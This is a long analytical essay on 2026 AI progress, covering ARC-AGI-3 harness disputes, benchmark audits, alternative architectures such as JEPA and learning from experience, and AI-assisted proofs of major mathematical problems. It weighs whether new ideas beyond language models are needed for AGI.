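| Model | Date in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

These figures leave out Astra's better-known score of 99.9%, which it achieved with a different harness.

### The argument about the harness

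OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% and looked at how ARC Prize had run the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on each move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

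OpenAI changed both settings. Its harness kept the reasoning. When the record grew too long, the harness replaced it with a summary (OpenAI calls this compaction). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many tokens.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the comparison is unfair to Opus 5 because OpenAI used the easier public games, while Opus 5's score came from the private ones.

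Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's complaint. The Decoder reports that he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer, as long as the company reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize had good reason to rule out custom harnesses. One from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another the score stayed at 0%. The harness's builders had supplied a strategy for some games, and it didn't work on others.

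When Astra came out on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compacted long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

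Memory made a large difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with the adapter scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result with the Standard harness. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many news reports did, because Astra had the adapter and Sol had the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

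The Standard figure is better for comparing models from different companies. The adapter figure seems more relevant for judging what an AI system can do, because customers can use those features and human testers also remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should need only the Standard harness.

With the adapter, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, compared with roughly $13 for a person's attempt, but cost isn't part of Chollet's definition, which concerns knowledge and practice.

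ARC Prize calls the result a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. It had said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Newer models have almost no room to improve on 99.9%. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* instead compares Astra with its November rivals on programming, office work and science.

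It is unclear what changed between March and September. The harness accounts for the difference between Astra's two scores, but the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% must come mainly from the model. OpenAI may have used more compute, a wider range of RL tasks, practice on similar games or a new idea it hasn't published. The private games make narrow practice a less likely explanation than it was for the earlier puzzles, but they don't rule it out.

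### A mathematics test that fell as quickly

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, is almost the opposite of an ARC puzzle, because solving it takes a great deal of specialist knowledge. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

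The two scores are not strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch released a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the early score on the rest would have been less than 9%.

Mathematics suits the current recipe very well because pre-training covers a lot of it and a program can check many final answers. More compute and better training could therefore plausibly explain the result without a new principle of learning. OpenAI has not published experiments showing how much each contributed.

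### Did a new idea arrive?

Supporters of scaling can argue that ordinary development kept removing the barriers critics named. By 2025 the leading companies were all using broadly the current methods, and their models went on to solve ARC-AGI-2 and Tier 4. In July 2026, Alberto noted with some irony in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that extending the line on the chart would put scores on ARC-AGI-3 near the maximum by the end of the year, and progress turned out to be even faster than that.

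Chollet's supporters can answer that reasoning models were a new idea. *ARC-AGI-3* calls reasoning at the time of use "the key innovation" and reports that base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. This strongly supports his claim about language models alone. Pre-training had grown enormously since 2020, but without the additional reasoning it wasn't enough for puzzles that take people half a minute.

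It is less useful against the current recipe, which already includes RL and longer reasoning. It is debatable whether o1 was a conceptual breakthrough, but it came out in 2024, so it can't be an idea that is still missing. o1 also can't explain on its own why models that already reasoned at length scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in spring 2026 and far higher by September. Either the same recipe improved very quickly or a company added something it has kept secret. On the public evidence, pre-training alone was not enough for these tests, but nobody has shown that passing the later ones required another idea as big as reasoning models.

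Chollet's position has changed in response to the evidence. In October 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) featured his remark that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". He said this in 2024, so it is weak evidence of how he sees today's models.

His recent statements are more favourable to them, though still sceptical. In spring 2026 he said that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The paper from the same period grants that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new problems. But it argues that they work well only in fields where they have enough background knowledge and a way to check answers exactly, whereas people can reason without either. It describes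 efficient adaptation that leads to major new ideas as "still well outside our reach".

Astra's result weakens that argument, because ARC Prize designed the games so that background knowledge would help very little. In its September post, which Chollet reviewed before publication, the foundation concluded that the progress was real but short of AGI. That is consistent with what he said in the spring.

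ARC Prize now plans tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. Critics could call this moving the goalposts. Chollet answered a similar complaint in 2019 by arguing that success at chess had never been evidence of general intelligence in a machine. His argument is fair, and ARC Prize stated the limits of ARC-AGI-3 in advance. But if every solved test leads only to a harder one, the claim that something is missing becomes hard to refute. The claim would be more convincing if its supporters said beforehand which result would change their minds.

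### From a test score to general ability

A high score supports a claim about general ability only if the test measures the skill correctly, the model hasn't already seen the answers, and the skill carries over to other work. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, fell short on the first two conditions. It has 500 problems from real software projects. A model writes a fix for each one, and automatic tests check whether the fix works.

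In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, out of the benchmark's 500. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A programmer who solved all 500 problems in her own way might therefore fail as many as 82 and score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could raise their scores without making them better programmers.

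The two faults push scores in opposite directions, so no fixed adjustment can correct for them. A model that gains ten points might be a better programmer, or it might have memorized more of the solutions that the tests accept. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of programming ability. Private problems, like those in ARC-AGI-3, make memorization less likely, but their scoring can still be wrong.

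The hardest condition to check is that success on a benchmark carries over to other work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude at one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. *PotARCin* (2026) examines the narrower question of whether a model that has inferred an ARC rule can reuse it in closely related tasks. For instance, someone who understands the falling-squares rule can also recognise an output it could never produce.

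Astra's other scores give some reason for caution. In the comparison that Hindustan Times reports, it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, and 29.8% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot. Robot control may fall outside the working definition of AGI, but business workflows clearly fall within it. The results show that a model can learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people and still fail many ordinary office tasks. They don't measure how far Astra is from human ability, because percentages on different tests don't share a scale.

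Even the comparison of moves covers only part of Chollet's formula. It counts Astra's experience inside each game, but not the knowledge it brought from training. Two players who finish a level in ten moves get the same score, even if one has read trillions of words beforehand. ARC Prize tried to make that reading useless by avoiding language and familiar games, but Astra kept its notes in a compact, code-like shorthand that it presumably learned from an enormous amount of code and mathematics.

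## Proposals to replace the language-model foundation

Most of the ideas so far for closing the remaining gaps add to a network that first learned to predict text. Some researchers think this network is the wrong place to start. Yann LeCun wants a system that learns to predict what it will see, and Richard Sutton wants one that learns by acting. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus would combine networks with explicit symbols, while the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects somebody to find the human brain's learning algorithm.

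### LeCun's objection to predicting text

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. He left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs. According to Fortune (2025), the company plans to build systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026.

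He argues that planning requires a world model, an internal model that predicts how the environment will change, including in response to actions. He thinks text can't supply an adequate one because people learn most of what they know about the world by watching it, and hardly anyone writes that knowledge down.

He also has a mathematical objection. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for 10,000. The calculation is correct, but its assumption that the model can't recover no longer fits the systems he is criticising, because reasoning models can notice a mistake and go back. They now complete tasks that take far more than 10,000 tokens.

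One of LeCun's predictions failed quickly. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. He can still argue that a correct answer in words isn't the understanding a robot needs, but that is a different claim.

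### Predicting without pixels or words

The obvious alternative is to train a network to predict the next frame of a video, but much of any frame is unpredictable. If a ball rolls past a tree on a windy day, a network could learn to predict where the ball will be in half a second, but not where each leaf will be. A network that has to predict every pixel will use much of its capacity on the leaves. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) says that generative approaches work poorly on real-world sensor data for this reason.

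LeCun's answer is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The network predicts a description of the missing part of a scene, in the form of a list of numbers, and learns at the same time what the description should contain. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied it to more than a million hours of internet video. LeCun, then still at Meta, was one of the authors. Training repeats four steps:

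1. A program cuts a video clip into small blocks and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives these lists and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the lists for the hidden blocks.
4. A copy of the encoder processes the whole clip, and the program adjusts the encoder and the predictor to bring the predictions closer to the copy's lists.

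In simplified notation, training reduces

|P(E(x), m) − E′(y)|

where x is the visible part of the clip, y is the whole clip, m gives the positions of the hidden blocks, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and E′ is the copy. The program measures the difference only for the hidden blocks. If the encoder leaves the leaves out of its description, the predictor loses nothing by ignoring them.

If the encoder described every video with the same list of numbers, the predictor would always be right, but the network would have learned nothing. To prevent this, the program sets the copy's weights to a running average of the encoder's recent weights instead of training the copy directly. The copy therefore changes slowly, and training can't improve the encoder's score simply by changing the target.

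### From prediction to planning

The pre-trained network can predict the hidden parts of a video, but it can't predict what would happen if a robot moved its arm. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. At each step, the predictor received the current image, the arm's position and its next movement, and learned to predict the encoder's description of the next image.

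To use it, an operator shows the system a picture of the goal, such as a cup standing in a new place. The system encodes the picture and looks for the action a that makes this difference smallest:

|P(z, s, a) − g|

Here z describes the current image, s is the position of the arm and g describes the goal. The system simulates 800 random movements, keeps the best ones and simulates 800 more that resemble them. After ten rounds, it carries out the best movement, observes the result and starts again.

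Assran and colleagues tested this in two laboratories whose robots were not in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a target | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
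| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

Each figure averages ten attempts in each of two laboratories, so 65% means 13 successes out of 20. In one laboratory, the researchers also tested Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating model, which failed every attempt to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2.

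This is good evidence that a system can plan with abstract predictions, and that such predictions can take less computation than generating video. But the planning was modest. In the comparison with Cosmos, V-JEPA 2 planned only one movement ahead, and the researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate goals for the longer tasks. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. They report that errors build up when the system predicts many steps ahead, the same weakness LeCun sees in language models.

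The experiment also changes little about the current approach except what the network predicts. V-JEPA 2 is a transformer, it learns through small adjustments to its weights, and it improved with more video, a larger network and longer training. When Assran and colleagues connected it to a language model to answer questions about videos, the combination did very well for its size. LeCun may be right that changing what the network predicts matters, but here his method worked both as an alternative to a language-based system and as a component of one.

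### What AMI Labs and its rivals have shown since

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). In September 2026, co-founder Michael Rabbat said that the company was still researching and building, and gave no product plans or dates, as Okaz reports in *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*. The newest preprints from LeCun's circle, released in late May, support the theory behind JEPA's target but show that current models are still brittle, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

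Other companies have made progress with the generative approach that LeCun rejects. Odyssey, a Californian start-up, offers a model that generates interactive video. According to the company, as reported by Inc. Russia, a system based on the model controlled several robot arms after a few dozen hours of demonstrations and recovered from failed grasps, although the demonstrations contained none. If independent tests confirm this, it will be hard to argue that generating pixels is the wrong way to learn about the physical world. Some caution is warranted, because Odyssey's score of 66.1 on a physics test came from a single run in which a program chose one of eight videos for each task. The average without that selection was 63.4.

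As a compromise, a university in Abu Dhabi has built PAN 2, a model that predicts changes in an internal description, as JEPA does, and then turns the description back into video, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). People can then compare the prediction with what really happens, whereas a JEPA that had learned to ignore something important, such as a crack in a cup, would give no visible sign of it.

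In January 2025 LeCun predicted that a better approach would displace today's kind of language model within three to five years, or between 2028 and 2030. In late 2026 language models are still at the centre of the most capable general systems, but his deadline hasn't passed. The robot tests can't settle his claim about AGI either, because the working definition excludes manual labour. He would need to show that a JEPA-based system plans an experiment or a business project better than a language model.

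### Sutton's objection to imitation

Sutton helped found the field of reinforcement learning. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and that a language model starts without a goal. Patel suggested that predicting the next token was its goal. Sutton replied that this doesn't count as a goal, because predicting a token has no effect on the tokens that arrive.

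His other complaint is that a language model learns what a person would say next, but nothing that happens later in its conversations corrects it. Someone who predicts rain, by contrast, can check later whether it rained. He told Patel that language models can predict what a person would say but "don't have the ability to predict what will happen".

Sutton's alternative has four parts. A policy chooses actions, a value function estimates how well things are going, a perception component tracks the current situation, and a world model predicts the results of each action. The system learns all four from a continuous stream of sensations, actions and rewards, without a separate training stage.

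The system learns the value function by a method called temporal-difference learning. After each action, it calculates

surprise = reward + new estimate − old estimate

Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, takes a bishop and then raises the estimate to 70%. The game isn't over, so there is no reward yet, but the increase makes the program more likely to play such moves. The program also raises its estimate for the earlier position. Sutton thinks a person can spend ten years building a company in much the same way, with each sign of progress reinforcing the steps that led to it.

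Patel's best reply was that imitation gives reinforcement learning somewhere to start, because a system that never succeeds has no successes to learn from. A program that chose 100 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce one particular answer about once in 10^470 attempts, whereas a pre-trained model may produce a correct answer once in ten. Sutton answered that knowledge only counts as a starting point if there is some way to test it, and that researchers who start from human knowledge tend to have trouble moving beyond it.

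They also disagreed about how children learn. Sutton said that infants wave their arms and move their eyes with nobody to copy, and that psychologists know of no basic learning process called imitation. Patel mentioned Arctic seal hunting, which takes so many steps that nobody could work it out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called such copying a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. He said that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

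That may be true of intelligence in general, but AGI in the working sense has to do work that people can do and squirrels can't, such as reviewing contracts. Much of that work depends on knowledge that earlier generations wrote down. A system that started from nothing would have to rediscover this knowledge or read it, and reading it would reintroduce much of what pre-training does.

### The era of experience

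Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, set out a research programme based on these ideas. David Silver led much of Google DeepMind's work on game-playing systems. He and Sutton expect future systems to learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, to act through computers and instruments, and to plan in ways that need not resemble human thought. The rewards would come from measurable results, because a human judge might reject a good idea that she hadn't thought of. A health assistant, for example, could learn from its user's sleep and resting heart rate instead of from a doctor's opinion of its advice.

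They support this with a thought experiment. A system trained to reason like the people of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by referring to spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Neither could have reached quantum mechanics by imitation, because people discovered it by making predictions that experiments contradicted. This is a strong argument that some discoveries require interacting with the world. It doesn't show that a system must avoid human text, since the physicists who discovered quantum mechanics had all studied Newton.

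Their main recent example, AlphaProof, also started with human knowledge. This DeepMind system, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, first learned from about 100,000 human proofs. It then generated 100 million more by trying out steps in a program that checks formal proofs, so about 99.9% of the proofs came from experience. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, comes closer to Sutton's ideal, but Silver and Sutton admit that such systems never moved from games and simulations to open-ended problems.

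The two men also write that today's technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", is already a strong enough foundation. So they call for a change of direction without claiming that an unknown principle is missing. Sutton was gloomier in the interview five months later. He told Patel that researchers have no good automatic method for making a network generalize well, and that when a network does generalize well, it is because people kept adjusting it until it did. This is close to Sutskever's view.

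The interview also complicates the use of Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* as an argument for language models. Patel suggested that Sutton didn't see them as a clear example of the lesson, and Sutton replied that whether they are one is an interesting question. They use enormous amounts of computation, as he recommends, but they also rely on a huge amount of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relies on human knowledge and is eventually surpassed.

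Silver and Sutton wrote in April 2025 that progress based only on human data was slowing. The prediction error of OpenAI's base models has fallen much faster since February 2026, which counts against that claim unless the improvement came from model-generated data. Their forecast that experience would become the main source of improvement looks more accurate, because companies now put far more effort into reinforcement learning. But the companies have added reinforcement learning to language models, which Sutton expected it to make obsolete.

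Silver is now testing the more radical version. He left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. Its investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience, with no pre-training. In September Fortune (2026) reported that the company had hired six "cofounders", four of them Silver's former colleagues at DeepMind. The company does not appear to have published any research results yet, so the only evidence for the superlearner is its team's track record.

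A smaller company, Induction Labs, reports a similar result. It let a model explore a computer's command line and used the experience to train a second model to predict how the computer would respond. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* says that the second model beat GPT-5.6 Sol at simulating a command line. Sutton says language models can't make this sort of prediction, and learning from experience made this model better at it. However, the article reads like publicity, and it says only that this stage of training used no human supervision, so the model may well have begun as an ordinary language model.

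### Marcus and explicit symbols

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are bad at applying rules to unfamiliar cases. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he discussed a network that learns to copy binary numbers. Its training examples are all even numbers, such as 0110 and 1010, so they all end in 0. When the network receives 1111, it outputs 1110, because the last digit was always 0 in training. A person would see that the rule is to copy the number and would answer 1111. A computer program with the instruction "output = input" would also output 1111, because its variable can stand for any number.

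Marcus concludes that general intelligence needs both operations on variables and explicit knowledge that a system can look up and reason about. He would keep neural networks for perception and learning from examples, and connect them to these symbolic components. Researchers call the combination neurosymbolic AI.

Marcus's example no longer works against large language models, which can easily copy an odd number. A transformer can move a token from one place in the text to another, and pre-training gives it a lot of practice in copying. The network seems to have learned something that works like a variable, although no engineer built one in. Marcus's broader complaint, that networks apply rules unreliably, has held up better. Models that can multiply still make mistakes in long calculations unless they can run a program.

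Letting a language model run a program combines a network with symbols. AlphaProof does this too, because its network suggests steps and ordinary software checks them by exact rules. Marcus can fairly count such systems as support for his view. A believer in scaling can reply that the software is only a tool, like an accountant's calculator, and that the network learned to use it through the usual training. Both are describing the same system, and they disagree about the future only if Marcus is right that symbols have to be part of how the model itself thinks, which neither AlphaProof nor the success of coding tools shows.

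His predictions have had mixed results. In March 2022 he published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and the models that followed were far more capable, although they continued to invent facts, as he had warned. Two months later he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would fail at least three of five tasks in 2029:

- follow a film and explain what is going on
- answer questions about a novel reliably
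- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that software can check

Marcus's prediction is more useful than most in the field because it has a date and tests that somebody could run. Models have improved quickly at code and formal proofs, where software can check their work. The kitchen task looks hardest, but Marcus could still lose if AI fails it, because AI only has to manage any three of the tasks.

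### Byrnes and the algorithm of the brain

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes defends a version of an old scenario in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superhuman within days, weeks or months, using very little computing power. He doesn't expect this to happen with language models. He thinks there is a simpler and far more powerful way of learning that nobody has discovered yet.

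Byrnes considers the human brain the best evidence for it. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and he sees it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts with no knowledge. The instructions for building it have to fit into a small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets without further changes to the design. He infers that the algorithm must be fairly simple and extremely general.

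He also guesses that once a system of this kind does anything impressive, reaching superhuman intelligence will take between 0 and 30 more person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, puts the equivalent figure in the millions.

One reader objected that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick results. A 30-page guide could explain the essentials of a modern language model, but it took researchers many years to get from those essentials to today's systems. The brain's algorithm might need just as much tuning. Another reader pointed out that neuroscientists have been looking for such an algorithm for a long time, so the failure of language models would be no reason to expect them to find it within five or ten years. Both objections seem right about timing, but neither rules out that the algorithm exists.

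No such system had appeared in public by late 2026, but this is only weak evidence against Byrnes's forecast, because he expects few warning signs. A language-model system that did nearly all cognitive work as well as people would count against the forecast. So would a brain-like system that worked but improved slowly, over years, with vast amounts of computing power. SSI, which says it is studying neglected aspects of the brain, could one day test the second possibility.

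### Do language models contain world models?

LeCun and Sutton both say that predicting text doesn't produce a proper world model. Researchers have tested this claim by looking inside networks. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or giving it the rules. They could then read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position. It was therefore using an internal model of the board, and had not just memorized common sequences of moves.

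In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark found something similar in a real language model. They could estimate a city's latitude and longitude from the internal activity of Meta's Llama 2 as it processed the city's name.

These internal models can be badly flawed. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks almost always gave legal turns, but the map the researchers reconstructed from those turns contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the real streets, making detours necessary, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

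Together, the studies refute the claim that learning to predict sequences can't produce a world model, but not the claim that the resulting models are inadequate. The taxi experiment supports the second claim, but it used a small network trained on a single narrow kind of data. A larger network trained on real maps, travel guides and street photographs might do better.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a more direct answer to Sutton. Astra probably could not have beaten the human baseline at unfamiliar games without predicting the effects of its actions and revising its predictions when they were wrong. Sutton could still object that the games are much simpler than the world, and that playing them did not change Astra's weights.

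### What the other replies answer

Reinforcement learning answers much of Sutton's objection about goals. A model that gets a reward when its code passes the tests has a goal, and the test results show whether it succeeded. Sutton told Patel that mathematics is a special case, because finding a proof is a matter of calculation, while the effects of actions in the world have to be learned. But Cursor's Composer learns from whether programmers keep its edits, which is an effect of its actions in the world. The problem of continual learning remains from his objection, but it is as much a reason to improve language models as to abandon them.

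Multimodal training, in which a network learns from pictures, sound or video as well as text, answers LeCun's complaint that text leaves too much out. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a single network trained from scratch on text, images, video and three-dimensional scenes. It is hard to say whether this is an extended language model or a replacement for one, and the distinction may matter less as more companies build such systems. The network doesn't answer LeCun's objection to generating every detail, because it generates images and video. Only a comparison between models that generate every detail and models that don't, with similar data and computing power, could answer that objection.

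Supporters of language models also point out that no rival comes close to their breadth. One model can write software, translate a contract and explain a tax rule, while V-JEPA 2 moves cups and boxes. This is an excellent reason to use language models, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to replace them, but it doesn't show how far they can go. In the 1980s, programs full of hand-written rules were also more useful than neural networks, which later overtook them.

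The comparison is also unequal. AMI Labs' first funding round was about a fifth of what outsiders estimated OpenAI spends on experiments in a year, and V-JEPA 2's encoder has only a billion weights. Small tests can greatly understate the value of an idea, as they would have done with the transformer. But supporters of any unsuccessful idea could make the same argument. They could strengthen their case without matching OpenAI's budget by training several models of increasing size, as Gundlach and colleagues did, and showing that their method improves faster than a language model on the same task.

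## Whether AI systems can find the missing ideas themselves

Most proposals for replacing language models assume that people will discover the new principle, but AI systems that fall short of AGI might discover it instead. Suppose AGI requires a new way of learning that human researchers would have taken twenty years to find. If AI systems can search much faster, the idea would still be necessary, but it might cause little delay. Someone could then agree with Sutskever about what is missing and with Amodei about roughly when AGI will arrive.

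An AI system may need the very ability it lacks in order to discover how to get it. How serious this problem is depends on the kind of research involved. A team in 2016 that wanted to improve on the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time, could have done three kinds of work. With faster experiments, it could have tried a thousand settings in a week. It could have solved a stated problem, such as making an LSTM train twice as fast on the same chips. Or it could have asked whether the network had to read the text in order at all. The third kind involves inventing a concept, and a team could be excellent at the first two without ever doing that.

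### Solving problems that people have stated

Open mathematical problems are a good test of whether a model can solve a stated problem, because it cannot have memorized an answer that nobody knew. Many of the recent proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. A Lean check removes the need to trust the model, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explains, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the code states the right problem and judge whether the result matters. Companies have wrongly claimed such results before, as when an OpenAI vice president said in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

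Epoch AI set up a more careful test in August 2026, using 68 unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main catalogue of these problems, chose them because they looked difficult and their solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra reached five, which cost more than $220,000 in total.

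The test is harder than ordinary mathematics because proofs must be written in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in May, the proof was 18 pages long in English, but the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

Repeated attempts helped surprisingly little. Astra solved five problems, including one in all six attempts and another in all four, but its 172 attempts at the other problems all failed. A stronger model seems to have helped more. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them from a single release by OpenAI that month. OpenAI hasn't said what those solutions cost, so higher spending may explain some of the difference.

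That release contained 722 manuscripts, most of them the product of a single prompt. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the release's Lean proofs and confirming that they were internally consistent. His check doesn't establish that each one states the intended problem, and he says he didn't understand the proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

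The same unreleased model had produced OpenAI's best-known result a month earlier, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million award. OpenAI set about 10,000 copies of the model to work on it together, and after 88 hours they had a proof that a breakdown can happen. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars.

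The proof lets an outside force push the fluid, which the official problem statement allows. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but it won't consider awarding it until a solution has been in print for two years. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge University found that the Lean code and the written paper don't contain the same proof. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

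In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed the harder version, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that they had not released a data file needed to check a key step.

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude, and the proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Forecasters on the site Metaculus had expected a solution around 2035, according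 to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

These results leave little doubt that AI systems can solve some very hard problems once people have stated them, but they give much less evidence of how often. When OpenAI announced ten other mathematical results in August, one of its researchers admitted that the company had also tried other major problems and failed. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that the company didn't say how many. In September, OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems and a few others, using about 300 billion tokens. Only 130 billion of those went into Navier–Stokes, according to OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes on his blog.

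### New concepts or new combinations

The Riemann hypothesis looks like an ideal test of whether AI can invent concepts. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao told Patel in March 2026 that people value the problem partly because they are fairly sure a proof needs "a new type of mathematics" or a new connection between separate areas.

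Alpöge's account, quoted by Mowshowitz, describes something close to a new connection. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a simpler relative of the hypothesis. One such proof, by Stepanov, depends on a property called multiplicity, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, operations from another part of number theory, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge had chosen the general approach, but he says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

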